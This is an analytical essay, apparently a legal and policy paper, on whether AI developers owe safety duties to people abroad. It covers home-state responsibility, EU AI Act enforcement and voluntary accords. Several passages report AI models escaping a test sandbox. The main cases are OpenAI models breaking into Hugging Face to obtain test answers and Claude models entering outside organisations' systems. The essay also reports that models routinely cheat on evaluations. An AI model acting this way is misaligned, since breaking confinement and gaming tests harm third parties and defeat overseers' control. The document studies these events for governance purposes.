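A company's promises also don't necessarily follow its staff to a new employer. Inflection AI was one of seven companies that made safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection shifted to AI tools for businesses. Microsoft had made the same commitments, so the public probably lost little. If the staff had gone to a company that had made no commitments, Inflection's would still have applied only to Inflection, and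 people who could build dangerous models would have been working for a company with no such obligations.

Duties based on consent bind only the company that agreed to them, so a developer might escape them by moving its work to a new company. The new company would still have a duty not to endanger strangers, because that duty applies to anyone about to release a dangerous model. Compensation for past harm is harder to secure. A developer could put a risky model into a subsidiary with few assets, and victims might then have a claim only against a company that cannot pay.

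A state also answers, at least in theory, to its population, whereas a company answers to its owners. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. Those people could include patients in Jakarta, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for getting the balance wrong. Owners can also give up the status, as xAI's did in 2024.

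A company has fewer excuses than a state for exposing people to a dangerous technology. An elected government can say in its defense that its citizens will share the benefits and can vote it out. A developer that exposes the same citizens to the same danger cannot make this defense, because they did not choose its directors and cannot remove them.

### Restraint between rivals

The governments in OPEC have agreed for decades to limit how much oil they produce. Oil companies that made such an agreement would risk prosecution, since American and European competition laws forbid competitors from agreeing to restrict supply. Two AI developers that agreed to delay their next models by three months could face the same charge.

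Companies that agree to a delay might not be able to defend it in court by saying it is for safety. An American engineers' society banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had decided that competition was good for the public. Courts are usually more lenient towards common technical standards, so an agreement to run the same safety tests would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than an agreement to slow down.

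Competition regulators have good reason to distrust companies that want to restrain themselves jointly. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers might likewise agree not to compete on safety and present the agreement as a safety measure. A government exemption of the kind that Amodei wants would make joint restraint lawful, but it should cover only agreements that officials can inspect. Until developers have an exemption, each can hold back alone, and they can lawfully ask for one.

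Companies today also have fewer lawful ways to punish cheating than states do. A state that suffers a breach may, within limits, take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations towards the offender. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic could close the accounts, warn other developers and complain to the US government, but it could not lawfully break into DeepSeek's servers to delete what DeepSeek had learned.

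Reciprocity works less well between companies than between states, but it can still work. A developer can always respond to a rival's racing by racing too. That puts third parties at risk, whereas a state can often choose a response that mainly affects the offender, such as a tariff.

### Where companies are easier to hold to a duty

States are usually immune from suit in foreign courts over their official acts, but companies are not. In 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli company whose spyware had targeted about 1,400 WhatsApp users. NSO claimed immunity because its customers were governments, but American courts rejected that claim. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge later cut the award to about $4 million and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. WhatsApp would have found it much harder to sue a government that had written the same spyware itself.

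The leading developers are also few and know one another well. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers often move between the companies, so a developer that breaks its word will probably hear about it from people it wants to hire. This pressure is weaker between developers in California and Hangzhou, and weaker still among the dozens of smaller Chinese developers.

Most developers depend on the same few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Suppliers and cloud companies could refuse to serve a developer that had not accepted common safety duties, much as some ports turned away tankers without a TOVALOP certificate. American export controls have weakened this source of pressure by pushing Chinese developers towards Huawei chips. Pressure through access to customers may last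 longer, because a company that wants to sell in Europe or India has to keep some staff, assets or partners within reach of the courts there.

The table sets out what each ground requires of whoever owes the duty, and how far a developer meets it.

| Ground | What the bearer must be able to do | Whether a company can |
|---|---|---|
| **Sociability** | Understand other people's demands, act on general principles and answer for harm | Yes, through its officers, if the duty rests on mutual accountability. No, if it rests on living a good human life. |
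| **Consent** | Bind itself, and still be there to keep its word | Partly. It can make contracts and public promises but not treaties. Its government can stop it from performing, and its staff can leave for a company that promised nothing. |
| **Reciprocity** | Hold back, notice when others do not, and respond | Partly. It can hold back alone and respond by racing or refusing to deal. Competition law may forbid a joint delay, and it cannot take countermeasures. |
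| **Shared interests** | Have a stake in avoiding the disaster, and accept benefits from others' restraint | Usually. But its owners can lose only what they invested, and they can sell their shares before the disaster happens. |

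## Whether duties can reach developers through their home states

Even if a developer in California owes patients in Jakarta nothing directly under international law, the US government may owe something to Indonesia's. A company's home state is the country where it is incorporated or mainly operates. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the United States, which can order them to run a test or delay a release. An international norm could require the home state to impose the norm on its companies. Governments have already tried this indirect approach for factory fumes, rockets and seabed mining, with mixed results.

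### A smelter and a minefield

From the 1920s, a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and forests in Washington State. The province's courts did not hear claims about damage to foreign land, so the United States took up the farmers' case with Canada. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and set limits on the fumes. The precedent is weaker than its reputation, because Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for whatever damage the tribunal found.

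In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible without finding out who had laid the mines, because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about them, and it had warned nobody. The Court said that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. It also allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, since a victim cannot easily investigate inside another country. Indonesian officials investigating events at an AI laboratory in California would need the same leniency.

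Lawyers call the principle behind these cases the no-harm rule, and it does not depend on a treaty. The Court based Albania's duty to warn partly on "elementary considerations of humanity", which is close to Grotius's view that people must not injure one another even if they share no government.

### Reasonable care

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a much fuller account of the rule when it advised the UN General Assembly on climate change. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and other courts take them seriously. The Court treated the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment as a duty of due diligence, or reasonable care. A state must use the means it has to prevent the harm, but it does not break its duty merely because harm occurs.

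What counts as reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, what scientists know about it and what resources the state has. A state must make suitable rules for private as well as public operators, enforce them and monitor compliance. It must assess risky activities beforehand, and sometimes warn and consult the countries they could affect. A state that ignores plausible signs of danger fails in its duty, even if the danger is not yet certain. If the same standard applied to AI, a home state that passed a law on safety tests but never checked whether developers ran them would fall short. The United States and China would also owe more care than countries with fewer experts and less money.

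However, the opinion is about the environment, and governments disagree about whether a similar duty covers computer networks. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have said it does. Britain said in 2021 that state practice did not yet support a binding rule, and Israel has taken a similar view. Some poorer countries worry that they could not police their networks well enough, though the Court's approach should help them because it requires less of states with fewer resources.

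The reason for the rule also applies to AI, since Indonesia cannot inspect a data centre in Texas, just as farmers in Washington could not turn down a furnace in Canada. But customary international law depends on what states accept as law, and a good reason to extend a rule does not show that states have extended it.

### Failing to prevent harm and causing it

Some governments told the Court that they could not be responsible for private companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The Court replied that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate those companies, even if their conduct does not count as the state's.

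The Court had drawn this distinction before. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it. After Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation and Iranian authorities decided to continue it, Iran became responsible for the occupation itself.

If OpenAI carelessly released a model that shut down Indonesian hospitals, the United States could be responsible for having had no adequate rules. The release itself would count as an American act only if OpenAI had been following the government's instructions or was under its control, or if the government had later adopted the release as its own. Otherwise, if the United States had made good rules and enforced them, it would owe the victims nothing for failing to prevent the disaster, even if thousands of people died.

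### Answering for private rockets

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes further. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to leave room for companies. As a compromise, Article VI lets companies operate in space but requires their state to authorise and continually supervise them, and makes that state internationally responsible for what they do. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space must also pay for any damage it causes on the ground, even if no one was at fault. Parts of a SpaceX rocket fell near Poznań, Poland, in February 2025. If they had hurt someone, Poland could have claimed compensation from the United States without showing that the company or the government had been careless.

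A similar article for AI would require the United States to license and supervise frontier developers. Indonesia could then treat a developer's reckless release as an act of the United States. If the treaty also copied the 1972 rule on damage, Indonesia would not have to prove recklessness. A government that had to pay for any damage would have a strong reason to send inspectors.

Few companies stood to lose from Article VI when governments accepted it, because private spaceflight barely existed. Under a similar rule for AI, the United States would have to accept open-ended liability for some of its most valuable companies. It might agree to a limited version, in which developers bought insurance up to a fixed sum and the government covered part of any damages above it. American law already treats rocket launches roughly this way.

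### The seabed and the American permit

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, deep-seabed minerals beyond national waters are the common heritage of humankind. To mine them, a company needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and sponsorship from a member state.

The Pacific island of Nauru, with about 12,000 people, feared that a company it sponsored might cause damage the country could never afford to repair. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a sponsoring state must take reasonable care to make the company obey the rules. The state also has some direct duties, such as taking precautions when the danger is uncertain. If it meets all these duties, it owes no compensation. The judges admitted that some damage might then go uncompensated, and suggested a fund to cover it.

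The Seabed Disputes Chamber refused to set a lower general standard for poorer states that sponsor mining companies, because companies might then register wherever the rules were weakest, as some shipowners do. The climate opinion requires less of states with fewer resources, which could create that problem for AI. A developer could move to a small country that truthfully said it could not afford a regulator. Holding every country that hosts a frontier developer to the same standard would be safer, since no country has to host one.

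The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, spent years working within the seabed system, sponsored by Pacific island states. In March 2025, before the Authority had finished its rules for commercial mining, the company announced that it would instead seek a permit from the United States, which has never joined the convention. Völkerrechtsblog's *From Mare Liberum to Make America Great Again* (2025) recounts how President Trump then ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 law that Congress had written as a stopgap until a treaty was ready. The company applied in April 2025. The American regulator merged two stages of its procedure in January 2026 and was still reviewing the company's plans early that year.

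In his article, Henrique Marcos traces the order back to Grotius's defence of free seas. Grotius thought that nobody could use up the sea by sailing on it, but when a miner takes a lump of metal from the seabed, nobody else can take that lump.

If a company leaves the system, members of the convention may not recognise the mining rights it obtains outside it. The Metals Company also depends on a ship owned by Allseas, a contractor based in Switzerland, and on a smelter in Japan. Both countries are members, and they could probably do more to stop the mining than the Authority can, if they were willing to quarrel with the United States. An AI treaty would face a worse version of this problem if the United States stayed out, because the developers who most needed to be covered would be outside it from the start.

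### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The escape that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 happened while the company was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards and confined them to an environment without internet access. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models had carried it out. Nobody seems to have told the models to break in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*).

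The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) pointed out that both companies are American, so the intrusion alone gives no other state a claim. But HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reported that Hugging Face was still checking that month whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. Criminal law might not help foreign customers much. Britain's main hacking offence requires a person who intends to gain access and knows they don't have permission.

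Suppose that the models had also disabled the records of a hospital in Jakarta, and that patients had died. Indonesia could take up its citizens' claims, but the citizens would normally have to try the American courts first, and Indonesia could not claim for foreign patients. It would do better to claim for an injury on its own territory, which avoids both limits. It would then have to show that the no-harm rule covers computer networks and that the damage was serious. Deaths in a hospital would be serious enough, unlike the theft of some test answers.

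Indonesia would also have to prove that the United States had failed to take reasonable care. Arnold and Llerena supply some of the evidence. They concluded that laws in California, New York and Illinois requiring developers to report serious incidents arguably did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. Most of the reportable categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The other requires, among other things, that a model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Only California's law was in force in July.

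A few months earlier, METR had reported that AI models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. Indonesia could argue that this was a plausible sign of danger, and that the American government had the means to intervene because the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models in June.

The United States could reply that OpenAI had tried to contain the models, that nothing quite like this had happened before, and that hardly any country had stricter rules at the time. This would probably be a good defence for the first incident but a much weaker one for a second, since every government now knows that a model can escape from a test.

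Compensation would be the hardest part to win. In its climate opinion, the Court said a state can be responsible without causing any damage, but owes compensation only if its wrongful act has a sufficiently direct and certain link to the injury. In 2007 the Court found that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but awarded no compensation because nobody had shown that Serbia could have averted it.

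Suppose, to use invented figures, that such an escape had a 4 per cent chance of happening in a year without inspections and a 1 per cent chance with them. If an escape happened without inspections, there would be a three-in-four chance that inspections would have prevented it. But if inspections would have cut the chance only to 3 per cent, that figure would be one in four, and Indonesia would probably lose. OpenAI already believed that it had cut off the models' access to the internet, so a law that merely told it to do so would have changed nothing. Indonesia would therefore have to show that outside inspectors would have noticed the weakness that OpenAI missed.

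Even a strong case might never reach a judge. The United States withdrew from the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, so Indonesia would usually need American agreement to bring a case there. If the two countries settled instead, the United States would pay the Indonesian government, and the patients' families would depend on that government to pass the money on.

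### Rules for anyone who sells in Europe

A government can reach a foreign developer without its home state's consent by setting conditions for selling in its market. The European Union's AI Act does this for general-purpose models. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Office can demand documents, evaluate models and order developers to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

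The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Office has also questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It asked because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

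In late November the Commission was still gathering information on how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the Union, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also summarises an open letter, which says that AI systems attacked European computer systems this year after developers lost control of them. If so, European governments may have grounds for complaints of their own.

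Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether it covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the two OpenAI models involved was unreleased. The Commission could argue that a company that sells models in Europe must manage their risks from the start of development. If that argument fails, the Act will still cover models on sale in Europe, but it will not protect Europeans from a more powerful model that escapes before it goes on sale.

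*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggested a clause that would fill this gap. The clause would apply British law to any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom, wherever the company sold them. Britain has not passed such a bill, and even if it did, it could collect a fine only from a company with money or staff within its reach.

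The AI Office also has few staff for its workload. An outside study found its planned staffing inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people work on general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In July 2026 an amending law gave the Office sole charge of AI systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains.

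Few other governments have tried anything similar. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the European Union. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it found were in binding law. None of these jurisdictions outside the Union legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

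European rules might also protect people elsewhere, though Schwab and colleagues report that this is disputed. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents only for Europe, which would do nothing for patients in Jakarta. Safety measures built into the model are more likely to reach other countries, because making a separate version for each market is expensive. A European rule requiring developers to train models to refuse requests for cyberattacks would therefore probably help Indonesians more than a rule about paperwork.

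### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed putting similar pressure on governments. A new International AI Organization would certify countries that regulated their developers to an agreed standard. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. National regulators would still deal with the companies, so no developer would have to reveal its secrets to foreign inspectors. International bodies already check how well countries regulate aviation and shipping and combat money laundering.

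The cleverest part of the plan is its enforcement. Governments are often tempted to let others punish violators, but under this plan a country could lose its own certificate if it kept trading with uncertified countries. This fits Hoffman's finding that treaties outside trade and finance tend to work better with penalties.

The threat would work best against a country that depends more on selling to members than they depend on buying from it. If the United States stayed out, members would have to give up American AI and every import made with it, which few governments would do for long. A group that included the European Union, Japan and India might still succeed over time, because American developers losing sales there would have a reason to ask the US government to join.

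### What treaty drafts would do

Most proposed treaties would also reach developers through governments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023. Most of them would regulate a model once its training used more than a set amount of computation, with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The paper suggests a treaty that would require audits of models, security and management above a threshold, and would let a network of national safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

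Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a stricter draft agreement in November 2025. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence before it is safe. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training, ban some research and track AI chips so that each country could check on the other. Companies would not be parties to the agreement, so their governments would have to forbid the work and show other members that it had stopped. The Call for Control and the Manchester Compact also depend on governments to turn their aims into rules for companies.

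All these proposals make the developer answerable mainly to its regulator. A Californian company that broke the resulting American law would owe its government a fine or an explanation, but would owe a patient in Jakarta nothing unless the law also let foreigners sue. A treaty could require every member to allow such suits. Without that, only the United States owes the patient a duty, and the patient's own government has to bring any claim.

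### When the home state refuses

The no-harm rule is easiest to justify by sociability, because it protects neighbours who have made no bargain and can offer nothing in return. Treaties add consent, which is needed to set exact limits.

Reciprocity gives less support. In the Trail case, the United States had reason to want a fair rule because smoke from factories in Detroit drifted into Canada. It has nothing similar to fear from Indonesia, which has no frontier developer. Shared interests could extend the duty if the danger threatened everyone. The Court said that states owe their climate duties to all other states because of the common interest in the atmosphere and the high seas, so even a country that has not suffered special harm can demand that a violator stop. A man-made pandemic would threaten a common interest too, but no court has applied that reasoning to AI.

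An unwilling home state is the most serious obstacle. The United States can refuse to sign a treaty, and it can try to stay exempt from an emerging customary rule on AI by objecting openly and consistently from the start. It would still have a moral duty not to endanger strangers, but Indonesia would have no legal way to make it act.

Relocation is a smaller problem for now. A frontier developer needs enormous numbers of chips, and American export controls restrict where the best ones can go, so the developer could not easily move abroad against the US government's wishes. This constraint will weaken as China makes better chips, or if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

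Openly released models escape the market rules most easily, because people can download them without buying anything. Liability for them is also hard to settle. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a local court can deal with the local company, but what the American developer owes is unsettled. Caputo and colleagues would offer open-weight developers free safety tests to draw them into regulation. This might attract careful developers, but reckless ones could decline. Only the home state can reliably stop such a model before publication, so its duty of care matters more for open models than for any others.

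A ruling on the AI Office's inquiries would show whether market rules apply to models that are still being tested. The International Court of Justice needs to address the wider dispute about the no-harm rule. The General Assembly can vote to request an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change, so no state has to sue another. Vanuatu, which has about 300,000 people, led that campaign, and Indonesia could lead one on AI without permission from the United States or China.

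## Whether developers' promises hold

When a state will not regulate its AI developers, people abroad can rely on little except the developers' promises. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia made safety promises at the White House. President Trump signed the document along with their executives and called it "morally binding". He still opposes federal AI legislation, according to Duball, so for now the accord takes the place of a national safety law.

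### Four layers of checks

The companies agreed to check their models in four layers, in a text that webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. It watches for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical threats, and makes sure its models don't hack into other systems.
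2. An internal team confirms that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the monitoring works.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and sees that problems get fixed.

The promise about hacking followed a summer of hacking incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test. OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders.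 An internal team can't do much if executives overrule it, so the direct line to the board may be the most useful part of the accord.

Auditors assess only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer that monitored its models for one kind of attack and ignored another could pass. None of the four layers requires anyone to delay a model.

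On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. The companies also promised only that they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

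Journalists disagree about how firm these dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding, while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord nonbinding. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what, if anything, would happen to a company that missed a deadline. The September document named xAI, but the December statement names SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. It is therefore unclear which company's board has to meet, and the committee that reviews xAI's models may be SpaceX's.

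### What "morally binding" could mean

If the six companies owe anything under the accord, it is because they publicly promised to do certain things and invited people to rely on those promises, not because a president called them morally binding. According to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsweek objected that morality is perhaps the last word anyone associates with corporate boardrooms. That may be a fair comment on the companies' motives, but people ask for promises because they don't trust the other side's motives to last.

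The person who receives a promise can usually waive it, so it matters to whom the companies made this one. A homeowner can let a builder finish in July instead of June, and the neighbours have no say even if they hate the noise. If the companies made their promise to Trump alone, he could excuse Google from hiring an auditor. If they made it only to one another, all six could agree to drop it.

The text better fits a third answer, that the signatories owe the promise to the public. They wrote that the four layers would give "each company, its customers, and the public" confidence in the technology. If so, neither Trump nor the other companies can waive the promise, and the White House could not release the signatories from it by quietly letting the deadlines slip. Congress could still replace it with a law.

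People outside the United States gain less from the accord. The signatories said they wanted a positive future for "the American people and the world", but hoping that a promise will benefit people is different from making the promise to them. If breaking a promise is wrong because it manipulates those who relied on it, an Indonesian health ministry that chose an American model partly because of the accord has a claim. The developer should at least tell the ministry if the promised audit never took place. A patient in Jakarta who has never heard of the accord has no claim on this ground, because she has not relied on it.

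That patient still has a claim not to be endangered, and the accord indirectly strengthens it. The companies wrote that these controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", so a developer that skipped them and then harmed someone would struggle to argue that a careful company would have done the same. American courts often let juries consider a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, though not as proof.

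The companies may have signed mainly to avoid regulation, but that wouldn't make their promises less binding. Someone who promises to repay a loan only to avoid a lawsuit still owes the money. A promise made at gunpoint is different, but a government has every right to carry out a threat to regulate. A promise arguably binds more if the public gives up a law in return for it. In this case the public probably gave up little, because Trump opposed such a law anyway.

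However, a promise made to avoid a law may not last once the threat of the law has gone. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett reported in 2000 that American companies cut their toxic emissions faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which made tougher laws more likely. If AI companies behave similarly, the accord will work best while Congress seems ready to act.

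### Seoul and Dumfries House

All six companies had already signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which went further in one respect. Sixteen developers signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more, including Nvidia, joined later. The twenty include Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI from China. DeepSeek is not among them, but in December 2024 it was one of seventeen Chinese companies that signed separate safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance.

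The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each would state the level of risk from a model that it considered intolerable, and would "not develop or deploy" the model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. The White House accord contains nothing as demanding. But each company sets its own limit under the Seoul commitments and can later revise it, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026.

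The Dumfries House Principles are harder to classify. King Charles brought AI leaders together at a Scottish country house in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, then worked out ten principles with them in confidential talks and published the principles on 4 December. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists them. Some could guide a decision, such as the principle that people must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. Others only state a belief, such as that AI is "an essential engine of human progress", so nobody could keep or break them.

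It is also unclear whether the companies promised anything. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls them signatories and says the principles' binding force is unclear. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names companies whose staff took part but lists no signatories, and says the aim is not to prescribe a system of regulation. In the same announcement, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, says the company welcomes the principles, but welcoming them does not commit it to following them. Critics may still find the document useful. Thesis9, relaying a report by Politico, says one of its practical implications is that anyone facing a very serious decision about health or justice involving AI should be able to appeal to a person. Journalists could therefore question a developer that welcomed the principles but sold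 a hospital system with no such appeal.

| | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | White House accord (September 2026) | Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who joined** | Twenty developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, three of them Chinese | Six American companies | Contributors from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, with no list of signatories in the announcement |
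| **Content** | Publish a safety framework, set limits on risk, and hold back a model that would exceed them | Four layers of controls and audits, with dates for setting them up | Ten broad principles on safety, accountability, fairness, work and education |
| **Addressees** | Governments at the summit, and the public | The president, the other signatories, customers and the public | Companies and governments that want a standard for judging their own choices |
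| **Sanctions** | None | None announced | None |

### How developers have kept earlier promises

Five of the six companies in the accord (all but xAI) had also made commitments to the Biden White House, most of them in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

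A zero in this study means that a company disclosed nothing, perhaps because it had done nothing or because it preferred not to describe its defences to thieves. The study also doesn't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. But it shows that outsiders could not always check whether a company had kept its commitments, a weakness the new accord shares. Auditors under the accord report to a committee of the company's own board, so in 2028 an outsider may still be unable to tell whether a company has done nothing or is keeping its defences secret.

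The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because a developer has either published a framework or it hasn't. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR listed twelve developers with such policies. All twelve were among the twenty signatories, having joined at the summit or later. None of the three Chinese signatories was on the list. All six companies in the White House accord were on it, though xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline. xAI promised a final version within three months and took about six.

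The contents of the frameworks are less impressive. The French non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them between 8 and 35 per cent. It estimated that a company that adopted the best existing practices from all the others would score 52 per cent. Almost none of the frameworks specified which capabilities would make the company pause development, which was a key part of the Seoul commitments. SaferAI campaigns for stricter risk management and chose demanding criteria, which partly explains the low scores but does less to explain the missing thresholds.

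Vague promises also produce disputes that nobody can settle. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published its safety information only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments required transparency but set no deadline, so each side could defend its reading.

The record suggests that developers usually keep promises that are cheap, have a deadline and produce a visible result, but do less well on expensive promises whose terms they set themselves. If that pattern holds, most or all of the six will have hired an auditor by the new year. It is much more doubtful that their minimum standards will be strict enough to delay a profitable model.

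### The chemical industry's promise

The chemical industry made similar promises after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The main American trade association required its members to adopt a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care, but for years it published no results for individual plants and expelled nobody for failing to meet the code.

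Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used government records of toxic emissions from more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some comparisons more slowly.

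A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, covering 1988 to 2001, tried to account for differences between the companies that chose to join and those that didn't. It estimated that taking part raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. But the same researchers found that taking part also prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly harms people downwind. If AI developers are similar, the accord should do more to prevent escapes like OpenAI's, which embarrass the developer and interrupt its work, than to protect a foreign hospital from a criminal with a downloaded model.

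Six famous AI companies can watch one another more easily than scores of chemical firms could, and journalists follow them closely. King and Lenox, however, could show that Responsible Care was not working because a 1986 law made American plants report their emissions every year, whether or not they had joined. No comparable public record exists of how often AI models cause or nearly cause harm.

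### Promises that a court can enforce

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some promises about AI safety enforceable. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about its compliance, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

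Under SB 53 the developer still writes its own promises, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that never promised to pause cannot be fined for continuing, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise less. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI, which had written the framework, answered that the wording required them only in narrower circumstances.

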